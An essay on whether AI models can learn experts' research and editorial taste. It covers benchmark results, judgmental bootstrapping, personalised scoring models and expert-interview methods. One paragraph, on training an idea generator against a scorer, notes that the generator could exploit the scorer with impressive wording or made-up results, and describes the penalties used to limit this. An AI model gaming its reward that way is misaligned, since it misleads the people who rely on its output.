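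Experts sometimes agree closely. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' aesthetic judgments and compared each person's ranking with the group's. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when the experts compared pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores.

### How the 77% comes about, and what it leaves out

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would get 77% of the 92 pairs in the finished test right. A right answer is one that agrees with the verdict of one researcher, who had judged both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. These conditions left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which cut the total to 92.

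Most of these pairs match proposals for two different questions, and often no outside researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one, and ignored ties. This adds noise, because a more generous researcher may have scored the weaker proposal. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Agreement dropped to about 70% when the team removed the four most common proposals. A single researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts. So 77% is a reasonable but imprecise middle figure.

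The figure also comes from easy pairs. Each of the 45 questions had three proposals, which gives 135 pairs that answer the same question, but the final test includes only 18 of them. The rest were mostly close calls or pairs that nobody felt sure about, the cases where a good judge would be most useful. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly narrowed 35,209 submissions to a machine-learning conference to 1,099 proposals, partly by dropping papers on which reviewers disagreed and papers with middling scores for soundness.

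This kind of filtering is sensible for a test of models, since a model shouldn't be marked wrong for missing a verdict that no other expert shares. It would be a mistake for a company that wants its own editor's judgment, because the pairs on which she disagrees with other editors show what is particular to her. Filtering by her own confidence and consistency makes more sense. Discussing her verdicts with a colleague would catch her misreadings but might also bring in the colleague's taste, so rechecking them alone is probably safer.

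### How models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Each model saw the rubric the researchers had used and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 did best at 60%, then Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 got 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so only Fable 5's score is distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly, and the order of the others means little. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

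Some of the models' errors occurred because they took into account how well a proposal answered its question, even though the rubric's instructions were not to worry about this. When both proposals answered the same question and Fable 5 was shown that question, it was right only 31% of the time, compared with 69% for proposals with different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there are only 18 such pairs.

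Swapping the order of the proposals also moved one model's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. That model was erratic in general, since asking it again in the same order moved its probabilities by 16 points. Fable 5's probabilities moved by about four points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the team had averaged their answers over both orders.

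Critics of the study objected that neither side had enough time. Each researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, and the models did fairly little reasoning and couldn't search the literature. Critics also objected that the researchers could talk to a colleague and the models could not. Both points seem fair. The 77% figure is for researchers who had discussed the proposals. When working alone, the same people had agreed on hardly more than half of the unfiltered pairs. The results show that these models predict quick expert verdicts poorly, but are weaker evidence about what a model or a researcher could do with a day to think.

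For anyone writing guidance, the most useful part of the study is a test of what to put in the prompt. The team gave models the rubric, a large set of the researchers' past judgments, both, or neither. The past judgments included scores, rankings and comments, and came from different questions than the test pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right:

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
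|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

The rubric helped all five models at least a little. Adding examples to it helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but hurt Opus 5, and the average over the five models was 54.6% with or without the examples.

The models' written justifications suggest why the examples helped so little. One model wrote that a certain researcher usually gave a 3 and marked down projects built on synthetic data, then looked for those features in the new pair. Baig and colleagues consider this a poor shortcut because it doesn't assess whether a project would matter. It could help predict one person's scores, but it will fail when a proposal uses a technique that person has never commented on. The examples may also have been poor because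 they included medium-confidence judgments, which other researchers shared no more often than chance. An editor's carefully checked verdicts might work better.

### Checking experts against results

In TASTE, a verdict is correct if it matches a researcher's. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones succeeded. Researchers in other fields have checked expert verdicts against later outcomes, and the experts did poorly.

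In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in language processing which of two ideas from published papers had scored better on standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Individual specialists matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is also close to chance. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, rather than on anyone's opinion of the ideas, got 64.4% right.

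Web design offers a clearer case of experts agreeing and being wrong. Companies often show real visitors two versions of a page and record which one leads more of them to buy or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners to pick the winners of 50 such tests, all with statistically significant results. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This means they gave the same answer on roughly three pairs in four, much like the researchers on the final TASTE pairs. But they picked the real winner only 48.5% of the time. A majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and the picks the practitioners felt confident about were right 49.3% of the time.

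Dooskin attributes this to shared folk wisdom about what makes a good page. By one calculation, the 15 practitioners' opinions were worth fewer than two independent ones. Dooskin's company sells software that predicts the results of these tests, so it benefits if human experts look bad. The sample of 50 pairs is also small, and it may be impossible for anyone to predict such tests from screenshots. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about strong confidence, which went with more agreement among the safety researchers but not with being right among these practitioners.

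Expert opinion of an idea can also change once the idea is carried out. In one experiment, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from people. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* followed up on some of those ideas. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 24 of them from AI and 19 from people (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). They spent roughly 100 hours on each idea (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025), and other experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. In these reviews, the AI ideas lost their advantage (Kanke, *RTASTE*, 2026). The reviews were still opinions, but they were based on real results.

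*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models on the quality of their solutions to machine-learning problems and the computing time they use, not on expert opinion. The model being tested chooses experiments, a second model writes the code and reports the results, and the first model then decides what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same eight problems under the same rules, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4.

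Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 took both tests. It performed at chance level in predicting which proposals researchers preferred, yet it roughly matched the best experts on four of the TasteVal problems, with a ratio of 1.12. The tests call for different skills, since one involves judging a plan on paper and the other involves choosing experiments as results come in. On TasteVal, Opus 5 also had a clear measure of success to work towards. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on those four problems, its ratio fell to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Still, a model that can't predict what experts will like may be quite good at getting results, and there is no reason to expect that models which predict this well but get poor results are any rarer.

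An editor's taste is harder to check in this way, because the pieces she turns down never reach readers. Kanke avoided that problem in a study of AI agents that proposed experiments and ranked them. A separate program then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. The agents' first choices were the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but not demonstrably more often than the experiment each agent had written down first. Other models judged the value, so this isn't a pure test of results either. A publication could do something similar by running a few articles that its editor would have rejected and seeing whether readers finish them.

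## Building a model that scores as one expert would

An editor who reverses her verdict on one pair in five is applying her standards inconsistently. A statistical model fitted to her verdicts removes this inconsistency, and psychologists found decades ago that such a model can be more accurate than the person it copies. Language models now let people try this on essays and research proposals. It is harder to tell how much of what such a model learns is specific to one expert and how much any competent colleague would share.

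### A formula that beats the expert it copies

Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the simulation technique called bootstrapping. An expert rates a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers, or cues. A regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce her ratings, without using any data on how the cases turned out. To score a new case, the model multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results.

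In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) modeled the ratings of each of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's scores 0.31. Both correlations were low, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

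A formula shows when this will happen. The judge's accuracy is

r_judge = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C covers any accuracy that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that a high score on one cue matters only when another cue is low. A model that scores with the judge's weighted sum has an accuracy of G·R_e. It loses the part that depends on C, but its accuracy isn't reduced by R_s, which is below 1 for any judge who applies the cues inconsistently.

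For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's correlation with the diagnoses is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 77% of that, 0.24, plus about 0.05 from the second part. So replacing the psychologist with the model loses 0.05 from real insight and gains 0.07 from consistency. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes most of the slips, and a model of the averaged ratings had no advantage over them. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the model's correlated 0.33.

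The expert's particular weights turn out to matter less than one might expect. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even models with random weights could beat real judges. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), brought together five comparisons, including Goldberg's. The random weights kept only the direction of each cue, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the correlation with the true outcome:

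| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Success of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

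The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, but weighting every cue equally did better still. (The 0.19 for a graduate admissions committee is rough because it comes from only 23 students.) This evidence suggests that experts contribute by knowing what to look at and which direction is good. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did.

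In an apparent exception, loan officers predicting bankruptcies classified 74% of firms correctly on average, while models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. But after Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) later pooled many such studies and again found linear models more accurate than both novices and experts.

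Bootstrapping removes an editor's slips but keeps her consistent mistakes. If she wrongly believes that anecdotes hold readers, the model will reward anecdotes every time. It also loses any part of her judgment that a weighted sum can't express. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of the same psychologists' ratings, found that models that accounted for the spread of a patient's scores fitted the ratings better than a weighted sum did. A weighted sum probably misses more of an editor's judgment than of a psychologist's reading of 11 test scores, because a joke that rescues one article can ruin another.

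These studies also mostly judged a model by real outcomes, whereas a company that wants its editor's approval needs to predict her verdicts. The success of equal weights is a concern here, because a model can predict an editor quite well without having learned anything particular to her. Suppose one editor counts argument twice as heavily as prose and another does the reverse. Dawes notes that two such scores correlate at 0.80 if argument and prose vary independently. If both qualities are also normally distributed, the two editors would agree on about 80% of randomly chosen pairs, despite their opposite priorities. They would agree even more often if good arguments tend to come with good prose.

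### From fifteen comparisons to a personal score

Someone has to score each article on the cues before a model can use them, and few experts will supply hundreds of ratings. Dawes estimates that regression weights for predicting an outcome need 15 to 20 cases per cue to reliably beat equal weights, which would mean about a hundred cases for six cues. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn each expert's judgment from 15 comparisons. Their experts, researchers in quantum algorithms, chose between research proposals that a language model had reconstructed from published papers, leaving out the results.

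First, a language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. For novelty, a minor change to a known method gets 1, a new combination of known methods gets 2, and a new basic technique gets 3. These scores don't depend on which researcher is choosing among the proposals. Two researchers can agree that a proposal is novel but narrow and still disagree about whether it is worth pursuing.

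Next, Fan and colleagues fit a set of shared weights as a starting point for everyone. The proposals come from published papers, so the later reception of the work is already known. Fan and colleagues gave three language models from different companies each pair of proposals, along with later citations, follow-up work and readers' votes, and had them pick the better research direction. The majority choice became the label, and a regression found the weights that best predicted it from the six scores. Fan and colleagues call the result a population-level preference, though it comes from three models with hindsight rather than a survey of researchers.

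Hindsight also helps improve the scoring. A "teacher" model with access to the later evidence rewrites the rubric to correct scoring errors, but the new wording may refer only to things visible in a proposal. For example, the scoring model kept treating new arrangements of established methods as fundamentally new, so the revised rubric specifies a score of 2 for these. A revision is kept only if it improves accuracy on proposals other than those that prompted it. This process, the "privileged hindsight distillation" of the title, raised agreement with the panel from 67% to 83% when GPT-5.5 did the scoring.

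The last step adjusts the shared preference to one researcher. For proposals A and B, the program computes

U = w·x + Σ αᵣφᵣ

Here *x* lists the differences between A's and B's six scores, and *w* lists the researcher's weights for those scores. Each φᵣ is the difference between A and B on a conditional rule, which applies only to some proposals, and αᵣ is that rule's weight. The model predicts A if U is positive and B if U is negative.

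Suppose A is one point more novel than B but two points less general, and they tie on everything else. For a researcher with a weight of 1 on novelty and 0.3 on generality, U = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model predicts A. With weights of 0.5 on both, U = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it predicts B. Now suppose the first researcher distrusts novel ideas that come with no explanation of why they should work, and A has no such explanation. A rule that subtracts 0.6 from the scores of such proposals would lower U to −0.2 and change the prediction to B. Changing the weights enough to get the same result would also affect novel proposals that are well explained.

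The program starts from the shared weights and adjusts them to fit the expert's 15 comparisons. If the same kind of error recurs, a language model proposes rules that might explain it. A rule can easily fit 15 comparisons by chance, so the program leaves out each comparison in turn, refits everything and predicts the missing one. It keeps a rule only if the rule applies in at least five comparisons, corrects at least one prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong.

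### Where the personal comparisons helped

Seven researchers each judged ten further pairs as a test. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right whichever proposal came first. The score gave more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared weights, adjusted weights and personal rules | 0.693 |
| Shared preference alone, with no personal data | 0.680 |
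| Shared preference with adjusted weights but no personal rules | 0.679 |
| Personal data added to random starting weights and the unrevised rubric | 0.670 |
| Best competing method that trains on preferences | 0.642 |
| Written profile of the researcher, given to GPT-5.5 | 0.481 |
| The 15 comparisons placed in GPT-5.5's prompt | 0.479 |

Adding the personal comparisons raised the shared preference's score by 0.013, or about one more correct answer on 70 pairs. Any of these scores could easily be off by 0.11. The comparisons do contain information, because a model that started from random weights reached 0.670 using them, but the shared weights seem to have already contained most of it.

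The large gap between the formula and the prompted models may come partly from the scoring, which requires a correct answer in both orders. Swapping A and B flips the sign of U, so the formula always picks the same proposal in both orders, but a prompted model may not. If a prompted model were right 69% of the time in each order, and its errors in the two orders were unrelated, it would be right in both only 48% of the time (0.69²), which is almost exactly what the prompted models scored. Errors are rarely that unrelated, so the formula probably has some real advantage. Someone who only wants a decent prediction could recover part of the difference by asking the model in both orders and averaging its stated probabilities.

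The averages don't show where personal data mattered. Two of the researchers, U04 and U05, judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. The shared preference gives everyone the same answer, so it couldn't be right for both of them on any of those five. After adjustment, the predictions were right for both on three. U04's total rose from four correct out of ten to eight. U05's fell from seven to six because of errors on pairs where the two researchers agreed, including two where the adjusted model wrongly predicted that U05 would choose differently from U04.

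So personal data helped for the researcher whose choices the shared preference had predicted badly, and on balance slightly hurt for the one whose choices it had already predicted well. Personal data also helped more when the shared preference was weaker. With a smaller model doing the scoring, the shared preference alone scored 0.538, and adding 15 comparisons raised the score to 0.613. The score rose unevenly, though, and was higher after 13 comparisons than after 15.

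Fan and colleagues also tested the system with 20 researchers in several fields, who browsed proposals without knowing which method had recommended each one. When the personalised ranking and a prompted GPT-5.5 differed and one recommendation drew more interest, it was the personalised one 68% of the time. This is encouraging for the whole system, but the shared preference may explain most of the advantage here too, since the comparison didn't test it on its own.

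### A separate scorer for each researcher

Fifteen comparisons may be too few to find a person's taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more judgments. Two researchers with PhD-level training each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 real requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Even at one minute per idea, that would take each researcher more than 33 hours. The language models GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same ideas.

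Gu and colleagues then trained five reward models, one on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests. They tested every reward model on every rater's scores for the other 80, asking which of two ideas for the same request the rater had scored higher. This shows whether a model trained on one person predicts that person better than a model trained on someone else. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly for the two human researchers:

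| Ratings to predict | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1's | 76.6 | 74.7 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| PhD 2's | 74.6 | 80.0 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 |

On PhD 1's ratings, PhD 1's own model does 26.6 points better than guessing. PhD 2's model, which wasn't trained on any of those ratings, does 24.7 points better. By this measure, about 93% of what the model learned about PhD 1 was common to both researchers. For PhD 2, the figure is about 82%.

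Even the small personal share may be an overestimate. Gu and colleagues decided when to stop training each model partly by how well it matched its own researcher's ratings on the same 80 requests, which gives it a slight advantage on that researcher. They also give no margin of error for the gaps between the two people, and the gap for PhD 1 is under two points. Two people are also too few to show how much researchers differ in general.

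The models trained on language models' ratings did much worse at predicting people. The one trained on Haiku's ratings did worse than chance at predicting PhD 2's, yet the one trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's 91% of the time. So language models share a taste that differs from the one the two researchers share. (The comparison isn't quite even, because the models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review with each idea.) This difference in taste is a reason to be careful with any "population" of language models, including the panel behind Fan and colleagues' shared weights, although that panel had later evidence to go on.

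### Training a generator on the scores

Gu and colleagues used each scorer to train a small language model to propose ideas that the scorer's researcher would like. The small model writes eight ideas for each request, the scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The small model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, for instance with impressive wording or made-up results.

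To limit this, a separate model rewrites each idea in plain, restrained language before the scorer gives it a taste score. Another model grades the original from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each grade *s* subtracts (4 − *s*)/4 points from the taste score. Breaking the required format subtracts another 2 points. There is no length penalty up to 2,000 characters, after which the penalty rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000. For example, an idea with a taste score of 1.2, a 3 on every quality and a length of 3,000 characters loses 1.25 points for quality and 1 for length, for a final score of −1.05. A version with the same scores but no more than 2,000 characters would get −0.05.

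Using Terra's own generator as the example, Gu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by leaving it out and asking Terra to choose between the results. Terra preferred the full version to one without the quality grades in 69 of 76 comparisons, to one without the taste score in 51 of 76, and to one without the rewriting in 45 of 76. The last result could be chance. The worst of these options was therefore a personal score with no general check on quality, even though the quality grades contain nothing about anyone's taste.

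PhD 1 preferred ideas from the finished generator to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 did in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, though the generator is small enough to run on a single machine, which suits people with unpublished ideas. More importantly, beating GPT-4.1 doesn't show that the ideas suit one researcher in particular. Testing that would require PhD 1 to compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from PhD 2's. Gu and colleagues ran this kind of test only with the three language models, and each chose its own generator's ideas at least 63% of the time.

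### Scorers trained on citations

If so much of taste is shared, it may be easier to learn the shared part from public records than by asking experts. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they appeal to David Hume's view that a standard of taste comes from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Under this definition, a researcher who consistently prefers papers that nobody cites has bad taste rather than unusual taste.

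Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained a language model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick a paper, rewarding it when it picked the more cited one. The best version picked correctly regardless of which paper came first in 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended. Although it was trained on citations, it also picked the paper that conference reviewers had scored higher in 88.5% of test pairs.

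GPT-5.4 got 81.6% on the citation test with no special training. Apparently, a strong general model already has most of what it could learn from citations about this kind of taste. It may still be a poor judge of a particular person's preferences, as the poor results on TASTE suggest. However, the researchers in TASTE were judging plans, and the pairs had no large gap in citations to detect.

Fan and colleagues directly tested whether citation-based taste helps to predict individuals. They replaced their own shared preference with a small version of Tong and colleagues' scorer and kept the 15 comparisons. The result for the seven researchers was 0.644, compared with 0.693 for the original shared preference and 0.583 for a general-purpose judge in the same role. The differences amount to only a few pairs, and the citation scorer saw only titles, abstracts and dates. Still, the results suggest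 that 15 comparisons are too few to correct a poor starting point.

Tong and colleagues also used their scorer to train a model that generates ideas. Three language models chose its ideas over those of the untrained version about four times out of five, but nobody carried out the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers collect few citations at first. If an editor or researcher is unusually good at spotting such papers early, a scorer based on citations would be wrong about the choices where her judgment is most valuable.

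### Telling an expert's own taste from shared taste

High accuracy on an expert's held-out judgments doesn't show that a model has learned her taste, because a model of a colleague might do nearly as well. The gain from a personal model is also limited. Suppose two editors disagree on a fifth of all pairs. A scorer that gives both of them the same answer must be wrong for one of them on each of those pairs, so its average accuracy is at most 90%. Perfect personal scorers would add only ten points, and some of the disagreements will be slips that no scorer could predict.

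When two experts have judged the same material, the best test is the one Gu and colleagues used, in which each expert's model predicts both experts' judgments. But small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. If two models give different answers on 10% of pairs, measuring a two-point difference in accuracy to within two points either way takes about a thousand random pairs, and hardly any editor will judge that many.

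Comparing two models takes far fewer of the expert's judgments if she sees only pairs on which they disagree, since the other pairs don't show which model is more accurate. A company could build one scorer from its editor's comparisons and another from a general rubric, run both on a large pile of drafts, and show her 60 pairs on which they disagree, without telling her which scorer chose what. If she sides with the personal scorer on 40 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random choices would produce that result less than 1% of the time. The practical gain may still be small. If the scorers disagree on 15% of ordinary pairs and she sides with the personal one two-thirds of the time, it is five percentage points more accurate overall.

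How individual an expert's taste appears depends on the general scorer it is compared with. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted only 54% of PhD 1's choices, which would make PhD 1's taste look very individual. PhD 2's model predicted 75%, so most of that apparent individuality was expertise that the two researchers shared and Haiku lacked. Having a colleague judge the same 60 pairs would show which of the editor's preferences are shared. Where the colleague agrees with the editor against the general scorer, both may know something that the rubric left out, and it probably belongs in guidance for everyone. Where the colleague disagrees with her, and she makes the same choice again a week later, the preference is probably her own. There may be only a dozen such pairs, few enough to go through with her one at a time and ask why she chose as she did.

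## Asking experts for their reasons

The obvious next step is to show the editor each of those dozen pairs again and ask, "Why A over B?" This takes a minute, because she already knows both drafts, and it keeps her talking about those two drafts instead of good writing in general. She usually answers with something like "B feels thin", which only restates her verdict, and telling a language model to avoid thin drafts won't help it much. She also tends to mention whichever difference is easiest to put into words, although the drafts may differ in a dozen ways.

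Psychologists and the engineers who built expert systems developed better questions. Their methods differ mainly in when they question the expert and what she has in front of her.

### Better questions than "why?"

In a think-aloud session, the editor says whatever passes through her mind as she reads a draft, and the interviewer never asks why. If she falls silent, the interviewer says only "keep talking". The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the rules in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), including a warm-up on an unrelated task such as mental arithmetic. The session produces a record of what she noticed and in what order: "hospitals, fine... who's this... still no number... oh, it's down here." An analyst might conclude that she wants the main number near the top and loses patience by the third paragraph.

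According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report a thought while it is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at that moment. Steps that have become automatic never enter short-term memory, so the expert can't report them. This is a serious gap, because automatic steps are a large part of her expertise. When Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared elicitation techniques in the late 1980s, thinking aloud also took longer than interviews or sorting tasks and produced less.

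Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed the critical decision method with colleagues in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the expert for one real case in which experience made a difference. An editor, for example, might choose an article she pulled an hour before publication. They go through the case several times. She first tells the story without interruption, then they build a timeline and mark each point where she could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next, what else she considered and what a less experienced editor would have done. The interviewer finishes with what-if questions, such as whether she would still have pulled the article if the main source had gone on the record.

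The result is a list of warning signs, each paired with the decision it prompted. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who often suspected an infection before the test results came back. More than a third of the signs the nurses described did not appear in the medical literature of the time. This is good evidence that the interviews uncovered knowledge nobody had written down, but it doesn't show that every sign was reliable. The method also depends on memory, and an editor who knows that a rival had to retract the same story may wrongly remember having doubted it herself.

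The repertory grid comes from George Kelly, a clinical psychologist who described it in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955) as a way to learn how patients saw the people in their lives. To use it with an editor, an interviewer shows her three drafts and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. "These two trust the reader," she might say, "and this one explains everything twice." Her answer becomes a scale, with each end described in her own words. She rates every draft on that scale, and then the interviewer shows her another three. Twelve drafts give 220 possible sets of three, so they can continue until she stops coming up with new scales.

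The result is a table of her ratings for each draft on each scale. If she gives nearly the same ratings for "trusts the reader" and "has pace", the two phrases probably mean the same thing to her. Kelly's question brings out differences she notices, but she may not care about all of them, so the interviewer can also compare the ratings with her earlier choices. If the drafts she chose score no higher on a scale than the ones she rejected, that scale doesn't belong in the guidance. In the 1980s John Boose at Boeing wrote the Expertise Transfer System, a program that interviewed experts in this way and turned their grids into rules.

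For an editor with one free afternoon, the grid is probably the best place to start. She doesn't have to recall past cases or defend anything, and the output is close to a rubric. The critical decision method suits rare judgments where mistakes are serious, and she might not face any of those in a pile of ordinary drafts.

### From "this draft feels thin" to a criterion

Whatever the method, the interviewer usually ends up with a vague phrase and has to clarify it with more questions. Suppose the editor has read two drafts about a shortage of nurses and says that B "feels thin". The interviewer asks where she first felt it. She points to the third paragraph, which says that hospitals are struggling to recruit. "There's nothing under it," she says. The interviewer asks whether a statistic would fix that. "No, there are plenty of numbers further down. It reads as if nobody picked up the phone."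 The interviewer suggests a quotation from a hospital manager who says that recruiting is hard. "That's worse. I could have made that up myself." The interviewer asks what she couldn't have made up. She looks back at A and points to a ward sister who keeps a list of retired colleagues to ring on Friday nights, and says that a writer could only get that detail by asking.

The interviewer can write down a principle: "Prefer the draft that supports its main claim with a specific detail the writer could only have learned by reporting." Unlike "thin", this principle can be tested. The interviewer can use pairs of drafts on other subjects that are identical except that one has such a detail where the other has a statistic of the same length. The lengths have to match because "thin" might have meant "short". The interviewer writes down which draft the editor will prefer in each pair, and doesn't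 remind the editor of the conversation.

It also helps to have a colleague use the sentence to predict the editor's choices on ordinary pairs of drafts. If the colleague can't tell which draft has the right sort of detail, the wording needs more work, even if the editor is right about her own reasons.

The interviewer in this example suggested both the statistic and the quotation. The editor rejected them, which is reassuring, because if she had politely agreed that a statistic would help, the interviewer would have attributed their own theory to her.

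### Models and people as interviewers

A language model can ask this kind of question too. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and called the method generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 questioned ordinary people for about five minutes about topics such as which online articles they would like to read, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It asked some people open questions and others yes-or-no questions, and had a third group judge borderline cases it had invented. A model then used the transcript to predict each person's answers on new cases. These predictions were often better than ones based on instructions people had written themselves, and people said the interviews took less effort and raised points they hadn't thought of.

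This is the right kind of test because it checks the interview against new judgments by the same person. But the participants were online volunteers with everyday preferences, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Five minutes may be enough to learn which articles someone likes but far too little to learn how an editor edits.

In *Data Therapist*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on specialists. Their system, which also used GPT-4, examines an expert's dataset and asks about its origin, its quality and any odd patterns. The expert can attach an answer to a single cell, a row or a column, and the system flags answers that contradict each other. In the evaluation, one expert worked with the system for 45 minutes, and a second expert from the same field then graded the resulting notes. The grades were high, but there were only four such pairs, and a colleague is unlikely to notice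 that the notes omit a step both experts take for granted.

Zou and Xu think the interviewer should be a person, and that choosing the right person matters more than any list of questions. In their BC Protocol, the interviewer talks through one decision at a time with the expert. The interviewer should know the field well enough to follow the expert, but not so well that they share the expert's assumptions. If a complete outsider asks, "Why is this passage good?", the expert explains only the basics, while a close colleague doesn't think to ask about the steps that most need explaining.

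The conversation is spoken because experienced writers tidy their reasoning as soon as they start to type. The interviewer decides when to stop, because experts would stop when the answer felt obvious, which is where they tend to skip steps. But an interviewer who goes on too long will get justifications made up on the spot. In the protocol's most demanding question, the interviewer changes something the expert has assumed but not mentioned. If an editor says that a story needs a named source because the accusation is serious, asking about a less serious accusation only gets her to repeat herself. Asking what she would do if every reader already knew about the accusation might show that she had been assuming they didn't.

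To test the protocol, Zou, as interviewer, and Xu, as expert, recorded conversations about plot and character in detective stories and turned them into 20 samples of reasoning. Xu also wrote 20 samples alone on the same topics. Three language models scored all 40 from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which:

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
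| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| What-if questions explored | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density are too large to put down to chance. The naturalness result is close to true by definition, since the scale gives higher scores for hesitation and self-correction, and the transcript editors were instructed to keep both. The row on unstated assumptions matters most, because the interviewer's purpose is to bring these out. The conversations did no better at this than Xu did alone.

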